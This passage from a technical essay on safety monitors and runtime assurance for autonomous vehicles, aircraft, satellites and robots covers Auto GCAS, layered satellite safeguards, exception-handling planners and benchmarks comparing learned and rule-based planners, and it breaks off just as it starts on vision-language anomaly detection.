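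Finding h is the hard part. An h that describes only the absence of a collision, such as the distance to the wall, is not enough, because the car might be unable to satisfy the inequality once it is close and moving fast. Designers can account for wind or other disturbances by requiring the inequality to hold for every disturbance within a stated bound.

### A fighter aircraft that pulls up by itself

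The best-known safety layer in service is the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which protects aircraft from pilot error. It continually predicts the path the aircraft would take if it began a recovery now and compares that path with a digital terrain map. If the path comes too close to the ground, the system rolls the aircraft until its wings are level and pulls up at 5g. It returns control to the pilot once the aircraft is clear of the terrain.

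In May 2016, a student pilot flying an F-16 over Arizona passed out in a hard turn, and the jet dropped from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The instructor was still shouting over the radio for the student to recover when the jet's automatic ground collision avoidance system (Auto GCAS) took over. The aircraft levelled out less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

The designers ranked preventing collisions third among the system's requirements, after "do no harm" and "do not interfere". For example, the recovery must not start during aerial refuelling or landing, or when a subsystem it depends on has failed. Pilots can interrupt it, switch it off, or choose a mode with smaller safety margins for low flying. Ranking the requirements this way was critical to getting pilots to accept the system. One pilot told researchers that a single unnecessary recovery would probably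 lead pilots to turn it off, which would leave them with no protection.

To decide how late the system should act, researchers in a 1995 study had pilots fly towards the ground at various speeds and angles and start a recovery when they felt they had to. The designers concluded that a recovery would not be a nuisance if it began less than 1.5 seconds before the last moment it could still avoid the ground.

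Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* reports that the system has saved 12 F-16s and 13 pilots since late 2014, while the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* counts 11 aircraft and 12 pilots. Both counts are undated, so the present total may be higher. Weber (2024), in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*, attributes 75% of F-16 pilot deaths to flying into the ground, and the Air Force Research Laboratory says the system can prevent 98% of such crashes. Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s* reports that the US Navy will also begin installing the system on its Super Hornets and Growlers.

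These figures come from organisations that developed the system, but individual saves such as the one in Arizona are hard to dismiss. The system also operates in favourable conditions, because the ground does not move and is already mapped, and there is usually empty sky to escape into. A car has to avoid moving objects that are not on any map, and a sudden stop can itself cause a crash.

### Four layers of checks on a satellite

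Auto GCAS overrides a human, whereas the software on NASA's Earth Observing One satellite had to guard against an automated planner. From 2003, an autonomous agent on board chose what to photograph. It could, for example, detect an interesting event in an image and schedule more pictures of the same place. Its planner, CASPER, used a model of the spacecraft that experts had written. *Safe Agents in Space*, by Tran, Chien and colleagues, describes how each lower layer of software checked the output of the layer above.

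Specialists on each part of the spacecraft first listed hazards. The team then added every safeguard it could build with reasonable effort, at every level.

| Level | Instrument overheats because it stays on too long | Sunlight damages an instrument |
|---|---|---|
| Operations procedures | Check that a timely "off" command follows each "on" command | Check the spacecraft's orientation whenever the covers are open |
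| Planner | Schedule "on" and "off" together, within the time limit | Schedule turns only while the covers are closed |
| Program that carries out the plan | Switch the instrument off if it has been on too long | Block turns while the covers are open |
| Flight software | Shut the instrument down | Put the spacecraft into a safe mode if the open instruments point near the Sun |

The planner looked ahead over tens of minutes, while the program that carried out its plans responded within seconds. On 1 April 2004, a software bug made a successful image-processing step look like a failure. The planner had already committed to the next step and could not withdraw it, but the faster program found that the step's precondition had not been met and blocked it. A later step was still an hour away, so the planner had time to remove it from the schedule.

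On 15 July 2004, a faulty safeguard blocked a transmission to Earth. It required the radio's voltage and current to be at the right level before the radio could switch on, but they reach that level only once it is on. A second rule then stopped the system from erasing the images it had failed to send, and staff on the ground downloaded them manually. The team had missed the mistake because its test equipment had no radio and simulated the readings of one that was already on.

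Errors in the expert-written models were the most common type of anomaly. In the four cases that Tran and colleagues describe in detail, these errors caused delays and lost work but did not endanger the spacecraft. The cases are good evidence that each layer tolerated errors in the others, but weaker evidence that the lowest layer would have stopped a real disaster, because none of the four required it to. Tran and colleagues acknowledge that this layer was "not foolproof", and they tried never to rely on it.

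### Deriving a monitor's rules from hazards

The satellite team wrote its safeguards by hand. SMOF, a method from the French laboratory LAAS-CNRS, automates part of this work. Masson (2019), in *Safety Monitoring for Autonomous Systems*, applies it to a robot that measures the brightness of airport runway lights.

The analysts begin with a diagram of the robot's mission and ask what could happen if each step came too late, did not happen or went wrong in some other way. They turn the resulting hazards into conditions that must always hold, such as "the robot must not enter a prohibited zone". For each condition, they list what the monitor can observe and which interventions it can make, such as a full stop. They also define warning states just short of a violation, so that the intervention has time to work.

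A program then searches for rules that assign interventions to the warning states. The rules must ensure *safety*, meaning that the robot can never reach a violation, and *permissiveness*, meaning that it can still reach the states it needs for its work. Without the permissiveness requirement, a rule that kept the robot switched off would pass. Finally, the analysts check that the rules for different hazards do not conflict.

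Safety and permissiveness can be incompatible. Masson discusses a factory robot with an arm on a moving platform, where the arm must not be extended while the platform is moving fast. A monitor that can only brake cannot keep the arm folded once the platform has picked up speed, so it can guarantee safety only by never letting the platform go fast. With a second intervention available, the program finds rules that are both safe and permissive. When it fails, Masson's extensions to the method help engineers identify which useful behaviour the rules prevent, decide which functions the robot needs, or choose new interventions.

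SMOF makes engineers less likely to write a bad rule for a hazard they know about. Its rules still depend on the initial hazard analysis, which people carry out.

### Checking a car's plans on time

A correct monitor is useless if it responds too late. Sha lists timing among the properties that engineers must verify, along with protection from the planner's faults and a fallback that works despite them. *Towards Safe Autonomous Driving* (Moller, Neher and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype designed with timing in mind, in which the car's main computer plans its path and a separate small processor with a real-time operating system checks each plan.

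The monitor first checks whether the car could physically follow the path. For example, the path's maximum curvature is tan(δ)/L, where δ is the largest steering angle and L is the distance between the axles. For a car with a steering limit of 35 degrees and axles 2.8 metres apart, the minimum turning radius is 4 metres, so the monitor would reject a plan with a tighter bend. It also signals a failure if no new plan arrives within a set time, since the planning software may have crashed.

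Moller and colleagues ran the same checks on a fast desktop computer for comparison.

| | Small real-time processor | Desktop computer |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per check | 1.10 ms | 0.17 ms |
| Longest time | 1.20 ms | 1.53 ms |
| Largest deviation from the average | 9.3% | 779% |

The desktop was more than six times as fast on average, but its slowest check took longer than any on the small processor. For a safety layer, the slowest check matters more than the average. Both times are far below the 100 milliseconds that Moller and colleagues cite as the maximum response time for an autonomous vehicle.

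The prototype shows that such checks can run predictably on modest hardware, but it does not yet show that they make a car safe. It did not check for collisions, its fallback was unfinished, and it used recorded plans. Messages from the main computer also sometimes arrived late under heavy load.

### Safe driving and failed missions

A car can avoid every collision and still go where it should not. Tsai and Hariri (2026), in *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, tested this in a highway simulator. Each car had to pass certain checkpoints, stay out of restricted areas and reach its goal before its fuel budget ran out. They corrupted the planner's commands so that the car would skip a checkpoint, enter a restricted area or waste too much of its budget.

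One monitor predicts several steps ahead and rejects a command if the car would become unsafe or could no longer complete its mission. Its fallback slows the car and keeps it in its lane. A comparison with other monitors used 108 simulated runs for each.

| Monitor | Missions completed | Mission faults detected | Runs with a restricted-area violation | Average fallbacks per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
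| None | 44% | 0% | 31% | 0 |
| Simplex, driving safety only | 44% | 0% | 31% | 1.4 |
| Mission rules, present state only | 44% | 41% | 29% | 30.3 |
| Driving safety and mission, looking ahead | 73% | 59% | 15% | 5.4 |

The Simplex monitor responded to collision risks but detected none of the mission faults, because it had no information about checkpoints, restricted areas or fuel. The monitor that checked only the present state detected many of these faults, but the system completed no more missions with it than with no monitor. It often intervened too late to save the mission.

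The improvement from 44% to 73% is large, though more than a quarter of the missions still failed. Tsai and Hariri also tested only the kinds of fault their monitor is designed to detect. The experiment therefore supports adding mission rules to a safety layer, but does not test how the layer would handle other kinds of fault.

### Listing hazards instead of causes

A safety layer can work in a scenario that no expert anticipated, because it does not have to identify what went wrong. An F-16 may be diving because its pilot is unconscious, distracted or disoriented, or for a reason nobody has thought of. In each case, Auto GCAS uses only the aircraft's motion, its position and the shape of the terrain. A list of harms to guard against can also be much shorter than a list of their causes. McCarthy's traveller could always think of another reason why a river crossing might fail, but many of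 those reasons lead to the same few harms, such as people ending up in the water.

A separate layer helps with some of the gaps described earlier. A planner whose model contains only cars and garbage trucks cannot correctly represent a fallen tree, but a monitor that brakes for any solid object would still stop the car. Bansal and colleagues apply the same reasoning to perception. A typical object detector both detects objects and classifies them, so a classification error can cause it to miss an object. Their safety layer uses a simpler, verifiable algorithm that only detects obstacles. In simulation, it protected a car running Baidu's Apollo driving software when the main detector missed an obstacle. The Uber car in Tempe kept changing its classification of the woman ahead, and a layer like this would not have needed to classify her before braking.

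The layer must also detect the hazard early enough. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles*, use the term *inevitable failure set* for the states from which no action can prevent an accident. Suppose the car from the wall example is travelling at 10 metres per second (36 kilometres an hour) when a child steps out 8 metres ahead. The car needs 10 metres to stop, so even if the fallback brakes instantly, the car hits the child at about 16 kilometres an hour. That is much better than hitting the child at 36, but the only way to avoid the collision was to slow down before the child appeared.

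Zheng and colleagues therefore recommend combining a safety layer with a planner that prepares for several possible futures. Each branch of the plan must end in a state from which the layer can keep the car safe. They limit this approach to "known unknowns", events whose form engineers know at design time but whose timing nobody can predict, such as a child stepping out from behind a van. A live cable lying on the road could also be a known unknown, but only if someone has identified it as a possible hazard at design time.

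## The case for a planner that monitors its own exceptions and safety concerns

If a safety layer brakes for a fallen tree, the car stops, but the planner cannot work out what to do next because its model does not include trees. For such situations, the UMass group behind the 2022 claim proposes *metareasoning*, in which a system chooses both its next action and which of several decision processes to run.

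Most earlier research on metareasoning dealt with how long a program should compute. Some planning algorithms produce a rough plan quickly and then keep improving it, so the system has to decide when to stop and act. A robot crossing a radioactive site, for instance, would plan longest where contamination is lowest. The UMass group instead uses metareasoning to decide whether the main decision model still fits the situation.

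The idea has uses beyond gaps in a single model. The thesis *Metareasoning Strategies to Correct Navigation Failures of Autonomous Ground Robots* starts from the observation that path-planning algorithms that are perfect in theory sometimes fail when they interact with the programs for perception, mapping and choosing goals. Checking only the path planner can miss such a failure.

### Two levels of decision making

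The car that Svegliato and colleagues described in 2019 makes decisions on two levels. The lower level consists of the regular process, which handles navigation, and the exception handlers. The upper level is a small POMDP. Its states represent what kind of obstacle the car faces, if any, and how long the car has been waiting. Its actions are to wait, to edge forward, or to hand control to one of the lower-level processes.

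The regular process runs for a fixed time before control returns to the upper level, whereas a handler runs until it finishes. Each process then emits an *indicator*, a signal such as "success", "failure", "an obstacle is blocking" or "the obstacle is moving". The upper level uses the indicator to update its belief about the obstacle and select the next process. If the belief is close to "no obstacle", the system returns to navigation. If the belief is concentrated on one type of obstacle, the system runs the handler for that type. If no handler fits, it runs a default handler that transfers control to a person.

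This division avoids the need for a merged model. With four waiting times and four possibilities for the obstacle (none, static, dynamic or erratic), the upper level has 16 states. The navigation model in the earlier example has 30 and the three obstacle handlers have 40 each, for a total of 166 states, compared with 1.92 million in the merged model. A fourth type of obstacle would add 44 states, instead of multiplying the total by 40 as it would in the merged model.

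The drawback is that no part of the system plans the route and the response to obstacles together. The car would not choose a longer route to avoid a street where garbage trucks often stop, because the navigation model does not represent garbage trucks.

### Four profiles for each process

Svegliato and colleagues summarise each lower-level process with four *profiles*, which the upper level uses instead of the process's internal workings. The table shows invented figures for a garbage-truck handler when the obstacle really is a garbage truck.

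| Profile | What it gives | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Transition, τ | Probability of each waiting time afterwards | "None": 95% |
| Exception, ξ | Probability of each exception afterwards | No obstacle: 95%; still a truck: 5% |
| Cost, ζ | Expected cost of running the process | 15 seconds |
| Indicator, ι | Probability of each signal, given the state at the end | "Success" if the lane is clear: 98% |

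If the system runs process p in state s, the probability that it ends with waiting time w′ and exception e′ is τₚ(s, w′) · ξₚ(s, e′). The reward is −ζₚ(s), and the probability of indicator i in the resulting state s′ is ιₚ(s′, i). These are the parts of an ordinary POMDP, so a standard POMDP solver can compute when to run each process. A process can be the solution of an SSP, rules that an expert wrote, or a human driver.

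Svegliato and colleagues also advise that a handler should cover a broad class of exceptions, continue to meet the requirements of the regular process, and end its own execution when it is no longer needed.

### One belief update in the blocked lane

Suppose the car has been driving with no obstacle in sight. The next table shows how its belief changes over two observations, again with invented probabilities. The table leaves out the waiting time and assumes that the obstacle does not change type while the car watches it.

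| | No obstacle | Static | Dynamic | Erratic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability after another stretch of road | 0.95 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Probability of the "blocking" signal | 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Belief after the signal | 0.21 | 0.40 | 0.26 | 0.13 |
| Probability of seeing it move on and stop again | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Belief after seeing this | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.80 | 0.16 |

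The first row comes from the exception profile of the navigation process and the second from its indicator profile. Multiplying them and rescaling gives the third row. A static obstacle is the most likely, but only at 40%, and the handler for static obstacles would overtake immediately, so it is better to wait a moment. The object then rolls forward and stops again, as a garbage truck does, and the belief in a dynamic obstacle rises to 80%.

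Whether 80% is enough depends on how long each option takes and how much time a mistake adds. The 2019 paper gives about 15 seconds for dealing with a dynamic obstacle and 8 seconds for a transfer of control. Judging by the route times in its test, the car spends those 8 seconds twice, once handing control to the driver and once taking it back, so calling the driver takes about 31 seconds in total. The automated handler has about a 20% probability of being the wrong one. If that mistake adds K seconds, the expected time for the automated handler is 15 + 0.2K seconds, which is lower than 31 only if K is below 80.

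The car runs the garbage-truck handler when K is 50, but calls the driver or keeps watching when K is 200. An expert has to choose K, and for an obstacle that might be an unpredictable pedestrian, this means expressing the harm of a collision in seconds of delay.

### Twelve obstacles on one route

Svegliato and colleagues tested the system on a route with three static, three dynamic and three erratic obstacles, plus three unrecognised ones that only the driver could handle. They counted an incident whenever an obstacle led to a collision or an endless wait.

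| Handlers available | Incidents | Share of time driven autonomously | Transfers to the driver | Route time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | – | – | – |
| Driver only | 0 | 51.4% | 12 | 750.2 s |
| Driver and static | 0 | 60.3% | 9 | 700.0 s |
| Driver, static and dynamic | 0 | 72.0% | 6 | 649.8 s |
| Driver and all three types | 0 | 84.3% | 3 | 599.5 s |

Handing control to the driver was enough to eliminate every incident, so the automated handlers could not improve safety further. They did make the journey faster and more autonomous. The full system avoided nine takeovers and saved 150.7 seconds, or 16.7 seconds per takeover, which is almost exactly the time needed to transfer control twice. The saving came from avoiding these transfers, and there is no sign that the automated handlers got past obstacles faster than the driver did.

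The car with no handlers was also an easy system to beat, since every obstacle on the route stopped or wrecked it.

The zeros in the table depend on the assumption that the driver can resolve anything. If the driver handled each obstacle correctly 98% of the time, they would complete a route with twelve takeovers without a mistake only 78% of the time, and a route with three takeovers 94% of the time. Automated handlers would then also improve safety, provided they made fewer mistakes than the driver. The test could not measure this because it assumed the driver made none. The remote worker in Austin who wrongly answered "No" about a school bus was acting as this kind of default handler.

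Svegliato and colleagues also drove a prototype on a real road past a parked car, a slow-moving car and an unpredictable pedestrian. This shows the design can run on a real vehicle, but three encounters are too few to estimate how often it would fail.

### The robustness theorem

Svegliato and colleagues (2019) call an exception handler *strong* if it is guaranteed to handle its exception from every state, *conditionally strong* if the guarantee holds only from some states, and *weak* otherwise. A system is *robust* if, for any exception that may arise in any state, it has a strong or conditionally strong handler guaranteed to handle it. The definition counts only automated handlers, not the human driver. They argue that all three obstacle handlers are strong and conclude that the car is robust.

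The theorem covers only listed obstacles. It also has the gap described earlier, because stopping never clears a static obstacle. The argument holds if a neighbouring lane eventually opens and passing through an open lane carries no risk of collision. Without these assumptions, the handler for static obstacles is at best conditionally strong. The model also leaves out the possibility that another vehicle hits the stopped car.

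A strong handler helps only if the system runs it for the right obstacle. In the belief update above, the car would start the garbage-truck handler while there was still a 16% probability that the obstacle was erratic. The proof puts no limit on such mistakes because it covers each handler only against the type of obstacle it was designed for.

Unlisted obstacles are also hard to detect. The car is supposed to call the driver when it meets something unrecognised, but its list of exceptions contains only "no obstacle" and the three types. It can therefore recognise an unfamiliar object only if its belief stays spread across the types. A fallen tree would not have this effect, because it blocks the lane and never moves, which fits the static type almost perfectly. The car would rightly drive around it. Broad handlers have the advantage that they can deal with unlisted objects that behave like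 listed ones. The same breadth is dangerous with a delivery van that also blocks the lane without moving, but whose driver is about to step out on the side where the car is passing.

Some hazards produce no signal. If a live cable lies flat across the road, the navigation process does not report a blockage. With the probabilities in the table, the absence of a blocking signal raises the belief in "no obstacle" from 95% to 98.5%, so the car treats operation as normal and does not call the driver.

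### Safety processes that run alongside the task

In a 2022 paper, Svegliato and colleagues proposed a *safety metareasoning system* that runs a task process in parallel with several safety processes, each responsible for one specified safety concern. A conflict resolver arbitrates among the safety processes. The system aims to minimise both the severity of the safety concerns and the interference with the task. They applied it to planetary rover exploration and found it effective in simulation.

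Parallel safety processes suit a system that has several problems at once and must still continue its task, unlike the 2019 car's handlers, which run one at a time. Parallel processes also make conflicts between concerns explicit.

To see why the rule for resolving conflicts matters, suppose a rover is driving towards shelter when one of its motors starts to overheat and a dust storm approaches. The process for the motor favours slowing down, while the process for the storm favours keeping up speed. Suppose also that the experts rate each concern, and any interference with the task, from 0 (harmless) to 4 (catastrophic).

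| Action | Motor severity | Storm severity | Interference | Worst severity | Sum of all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Half speed | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Stop | 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 8 |

A resolver that minimises the worst severity chooses half speed, while one that minimises the sum chooses full speed despite serious strain on the motor. Both rules optimise severity and interference in some sense, and choosing between them requires judging the value of the rover and its mission. The remedy for negative side effects described earlier uses yet another rule, which puts the task first and avoids harm only within a fixed slack.

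Graded severity has an advantage over a safety layer that only accepts or rejects actions. The rover can tolerate a slightly warm motor to finish its work, and when every available action is bad, it can still choose the least bad one. But choosing the least severe action does not guarantee that the rover stays within a safe set. Each safety process also addresses only a concern that somebody specified. If nobody thought of dust settling on the solar panels, no process represents it, and the resolver cannot weigh it against the task.

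### Learning where help is needed

In both of these designs, experts specify in advance what can go wrong. Basich, Svegliato and colleagues (2020) let the system learn part of this from experience. Their *competence-aware system* has a decision model with several levels of autonomy. A delivery robot, for example, might cross a road on its own or only after a person approves. The system models how well it performs at each level and what feedback people can give, then adjusts its level to be as efficient as possible, taking into account the human help it needs.

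*An Introspective Approach for Competence-Aware Autonomy*, a 2023 dissertation from UMass, describes a way to add to a system's list of states, which learning how often help is needed does not do by itself. The method uses apparent inconsistencies in a person's feedback as a sign that the state representation is too coarse, and then refines it.

Suppose a car asks 40 times for permission to pass a parked van, and the person approves all 30 requests made on dry roads and refuses all 10 made on icy ones. These answers are consistent once the model distinguishes between the two road conditions. The earlier planner didn't make this distinction and used one average failure rate for both. The method lets the system find such a missing distinction without anyone pointing it out.

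This approach has three inherent limits. The car can separate the cases only if it recorded the temperature or something related to it. Careless answers also produce inconsistent feedback, even when no state is missing. Finally, evidence accumulates only for situations in which someone was asked for feedback.

### Predicting failures from camera images

A robot that learns only from its past failures has to fail in a place before it can avoid that place. *Competence-Aware Path Planning via Introspective Perception* (Rabiee, Basich and colleagues, 2021) presents CPIP, a method that tries to predict failures without a list of their causes.

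They distinguish the class of a failure from its source. Experts define the classes by severity. A catastrophic failure, such as a collision, ends the task even if a person intervenes. After a non-catastrophic failure, such as getting stuck behind an obstacle that does not exist, a person or a supervisory sensor can get the robot going again. Nobody has to list the sources, which include blank walls, small objects, reflections and misread terrain.

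The robot estimates distances with two cameras, and it learns about sources of error in two stages:

1. A neural network learns to find the parts of an image where the distance estimate will be wrong. During training, a separate depth camera supplies the correct distances, so nobody has to label the errors by hand.
2. Two further networks learn which of those errors tend to precede a navigation failure. One looks at all the suspect patches together and the other at each patch separately. CPIP predicts a failure only if the two agree on it.

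The predictions change the robot's map. Each link between two places has an expected travel time and a probability of failure, which starts low. After each new image, the robot updates the odds of failure on that link:

new odds = old odds × (odds predicted from the image ÷ starting odds).

Suppose the starting probability is 1%, or odds of 1 to 99, and one image leads to a prediction of 60%, or odds of 1.5. The ratio in brackets is 148.5, and the new probability is 60%. A second image with the same prediction multiplies the odds by 148.5 again, raising the probability to 99.6%. The calculation treats the two images as independent evidence. If both show the same reflection, they aren't independent, and the calculation can make the robot too confident too quickly.

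The planner then solves an SSP with these probabilities. Suppose, with invented figures, that a corridor takes 60 seconds, a detour takes 80, and recovering from a failure adds 300. The robot should take the detour once the probability of failure in the corridor exceeds about 7%. A vague warning can therefore change the route even if the system never identifies the object that caused the warning.

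Rabiee and colleagues compared CPIP with a planner that counts past failures on each link. None of the test environments appeared in the training data.

| Setting | Tasks | Completed by CPIP | Completed by counting failures | Catastrophic failures avoided, CPIP | Catastrophic failures avoided, counting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indoor maze, real robot | 11 | 100% | 73% | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| One floor of a building, real robot | 20 | 100% | 80% | 9 of 9 | 5 of 9 |
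| Simulated streets | 100 | 97% | 83% | 14 of 15 | 9 of 15 |

The caution added little time. On tasks that both methods completed, CPIP took on average between 2% less and 4% more time than a planner given the true failure probabilities. The real-robot results cover only 31 tasks, but they are consistent with those from the larger simulation.

Separating perception errors from task failures also helped CPIP generalise. A single network trained to predict failures directly from raw images did about as well as CPIP in a familiar environment but much worse in a new one. Failures are rare and hard to collect, so a network trained on whole images has too few examples and learns the appearance of the training site.

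In a separate test of the predictions alone, CPIP correctly predicted failures more than 70% of the time for both classes. Most errors came from sources that looked very different from those in the training data. These errors matter more than the overall accuracy because an unanticipated scenario is more likely than others to look unfamiliar. CPIP also predicts only failures that begin with a perception error, and the implementation covers only one distance estimator. It would not have predicted the queue of requests in the San Francisco power cut or the conflict between Waymo's two rules about buses.

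*Competency-Aware Planning for Probabilistically Safe Navigation Under Perception Uncertainty* (2024) describes a related planner that chooses among individual paths in front of the vehicle. The system estimates how reliable its perception model is in each region of a camera image. One version discards paths near unreliable regions and takes the best of the rest. If no safe path remains, the vehicle backs up slightly and turns away. An unfamiliar object can trigger this response even if it belongs to no listed type, as long as the system gives unfamiliar objects a low reliability estimate.

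### What experts still have to write

The three main designs divide the work between experts and the system differently.

| | Exception handlers | Parallel safety processes | Predicted failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| What experts list | Types of exception | Safety concerns | Classes of failure |
| What else they supply | A handler for each type and four profiles for each process | A process for each concern and a way to weigh severity against interference | A map, recovery costs and recorded examples of failures |
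| What escapes | An exception that gives no signal or resembles a listed one | A concern with no process | A cause unlike the training examples, or one outside perception |

Classes of failure are the easiest of these to list. Rabiee and colleagues point out that these classes depend on the kind of task and stay the same across environments, while the sources of failure change. For example, a navigating robot can collide, get stuck or lose its way whether it is in an office or on a street. Types of exception are harder to list because they are much more like the things that can block a road, which are open-ended.

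The shorter list also gives the system less information about how to respond. A garbage-truck handler contains a manoeuvre suited to garbage trucks, whereas a high probability of failure on a link only gives the planner a reason to take another route. If there is no other route, the car still needs a handler, a safety layer or a person. A designer could combine the methods, using predicted failures to decide when the car should be cautious and handlers to choose the manoeuvre.

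Even the combination would depend on experts' choices about what counts as an obstacle. Rabiee and colleagues' robot treats a point as an obstacle only if it is more than 15 centimetres above the ground. It can therefore drive over a live cable lying flat on the floor even if it measures the distance to the cable perfectly, in which case there is no perception error to predict.

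## The case for replacing or supplementing written models with learned ones

Someone set the robot's 15-centimetre threshold before knowing what would lie on the floor. Many developers blame the gaps in decision models on this practice of writing rules in advance. They expect a system trained on enough varied data to cope with things that no expert listed. A learned planner needs no entry for a fallen tree, because it computes a path from the shapes and positions of whatever is around it. A general-purpose model trained on text and pictures from the internet might treat the live cable as dangerous, since warnings about power cables are common online.

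Learning from human drivers might also account for harms that a cost function omits. Most people leave room for a cyclist, so a planner that imitates them may do the same without a written penalty. Tesla's AI chief, Ashok Elluswamy, gave a related reason for replacing the company's modular driving code with an end-to-end system, saying that "codifying human values was really difficult", according to Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think*.

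### Ordinary driving

Early tests contradicted this view. *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2023) compared planners on nuPlan, a simulator built from 1,300 hours of recorded driving. Each scenario lasts 15 seconds, and the planner receives the exact positions of everything nearby. Scores run from 0 to 100 and usually drop to zero if the car causes a collision.

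The winner, PDM-Closed, is a rule-based planner that follows the centre of its lane. It generates fifteen candidate paths by combining five target speeds with three sideways positions, simulates each for four seconds, and drives the one that scores best. When traffic reacted to the car, PDM-Closed scored 92, a simple car-following rule more than twenty years old scored 77, and the best learned planner scored 72.

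Most of the learned planners were much better than the rules at predicting where the human driver had gone. But when a planner controls the car, a small error puts the car in a slightly unusual position, where the next error can be larger. In one example, a learned planner drifted off the road this way.

Learned planners have since caught up on ordinary driving. *Mosaic* (Le Large, Steiner and colleagues, 2026) lists a score of 93.8 for GIGAFLOW, which learned by trial and error, and 92.1 for PDM-Closed. But scores this high are little evidence of how a planner handles rare events. *Is Your Trajectory Displacement Safe in Long-tail?* (2026) warns that results can level off near human performance while dangerous rare failures go undetected.

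### Rare scenarios

*Can Vehicle Motion Planning Generalize to Realistic Long-tail Scenarios?* (Hallgarten, Zapata and colleagues, 2024) tested planners directly on rare events by adding obstacles, jaywalkers and new destinations to nuPlan recordings. The resulting benchmark, interPlan, has 80 scenarios, including construction zones, accident sites and lane changes in dense traffic. The learned planners had trained only on ordinary nuPlan driving.

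The score of PDM-Closed, a rule-based planner, fell from 92 to 42, and the best purely learned planners scored 25. PDM-Closed stayed ahead largely because it kept to its lane. It cannot change lanes, so it never reached the goal lane in the 30 scenarios that required a lane change, but it averaged 62 in those scenarios because it drove safely and comfortably in the wrong lane. It scored zero at accident sites.

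Hallgarten and colleagues then added a language model, Llama-7B. Once a second, their program described the traffic in words, and the language model chose to follow the lane, merge left, merge right, overtake, or stop and wait. PDM-Closed then worked out the path. This raised the score from 42 to 53, and the car reached the goal lane in 43% of the lane-change scenarios. But it avoided collisions in only 87% of those scenarios, whereas PDM-Closed alone had no collisions in them. Language models that produced the path themselves scored at most 22. Even in the better design, experts had written the list of five behaviours.

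Three tests from 2026 use other kinds of rare scenario. *Dash2Sim* (Ghosh, Pittaluga and colleagues, 2026) reconstructed 2,201 real work zones from dashcam videos from 17 American cities. *Agent-driven Long-tail Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (Gu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to determine how pedestrians behave in more than 230 scenarios. *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones* (Look, 2026) used HUGSIM, a simulator with photorealistic camera images, in which other cars may stand in the test car's way, approach it head-on or steer at it.

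The table gives the best score of each kind. The tests score driving differently, so only numbers in the same row are comparable.

| Test | Rule-based | Purely learned | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| interPlan (Le Large and colleagues) | 41.2 | 37.0 | 54.1 |
| Work zones (Ghosh and colleagues) | 53.0 | 32.7 | 57.5 |
| Simulated pedestrians (Gu and colleagues) | 64.4 | 38.0 | 65.1 |
| HUGSIM (Look) | 41.8 | 44.9 | – |

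The combined planner in the first row runs PDM-Closed beside a largely learned planner. It discards any path on which the car would cause a collision within two seconds, then follows the better remaining path, or brakes hard if none remains. It caused 16 collisions, compared with 25 for each planner alone. The combined planner in the third row is weaker evidence because its learned part changes the path only beyond the next two seconds, so it drives almost exactly like PDM-Closed. Gu and colleagues also tested PLUTO, which has versions with and without a rule-based final stage. It scored 61.6.

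No planner did well in the work zones, and all of them failed to make lane changes that the temporary layouts required. The learned planners failed in different ways. One, Diffusion Planner, collided in 52% of the scenes, compared with 2% for PDM-Closed. Another, PlanTF, rarely collided but made little progress.

Look's experiment separates planning from perception most clearly. It keeps the learned perception of UniAD, an end-to-end driving model, and replaces only its learned planner, trying sixteen textbook planners in turn. Nine scored higher than UniAD's own planner and seven scored lower. The best textbook planner hit a stationary car in 13 of 80 scenarios, while UniAD's planner did so in 31. The textbook planner had no advantage when other cars steered at it. In one such scenario, UniAD's planner escaped by accelerating, and the slower textbook planner was hit. In the hardest group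 of scenarios, WA-JEPA, the learned model that leads the table, scored only 13.6, and the best textbook planner scored 13.0.

### What the tests leave open

These results don't refute the case for learning, because nuPlan's reactive mode resembles PDM-Closed in two ways. The surrounding cars follow the same car-following rule that PDM-Closed builds on, and PDM-Closed rates its candidate paths with a function much like the benchmark's score. With the more realistic traffic in *nuPlan-R* (2025), learned planners did clearly better, especially in hard scenarios. Other features of the tests put rule-based planners at a disadvantage. *RAD-LAD* (2026) argues that rare-scenario benchmarks partly reflect the design limits of PDM-Closed, and reports that a planner without those limits performs significantly better.

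Results can also depend on how researchers run a benchmark. *GRID-Planner* (2026) reports a score of 57.3 on interPlan for a learned planner, higher than the combined planner's score in the table. But the paper also reports 52.9 for Diffusion Planner, while Le Large and colleagues report 24.7, so comparing the two sets of scores does not show which planner is better.

The main limitation is that few of these planners were trained on broad data. The nuPlan recordings come from four cities and contain mostly routine driving. *OpenLongTail* (2026) gave a learned driving model extra training on real and synthetic rare events. The best versions then had no collisions in tests with cyclists, uncommon vehicles or work zones, but still collided in 12.5% of tests at complex intersections. More data on rare events seems to help, but somebody still has to decide which events to collect or generate,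 and this resembles writing a list of exceptions.

Training on the whole internet depends less on such choices. Qin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Agentic Robots*, report that the general-purpose model GPT-6 Astra controlled a simulated robot arm in 42 tasks without any task-specific training. It succeeded 22.5% of the time, compared with 19.3% for the best specially trained robot policy they list. This is evidence that broad knowledge can carry over to physical tasks a model wasn't trained for. But the model still failed more than three-quarters of the time, and Qin and colleagues note that such models remain slow and costly to run.

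### Asking a model whether a scene makes sense

A slow model can still be useful as a monitor. A *vision-language model* takes in both pictures and text, so it can assess a road scene while a faster planner drives. *SAVANT* (Brusnicki, Pop and colleagues, 2025) uses one to find *semantic anomalies*, scenes in which familiar things appear in the wrong context, such as traffic lights on the back of a lorry. A detector may recognise the lights correctly and lead the car to obey them by mistake.

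SAVANT works in two phases:

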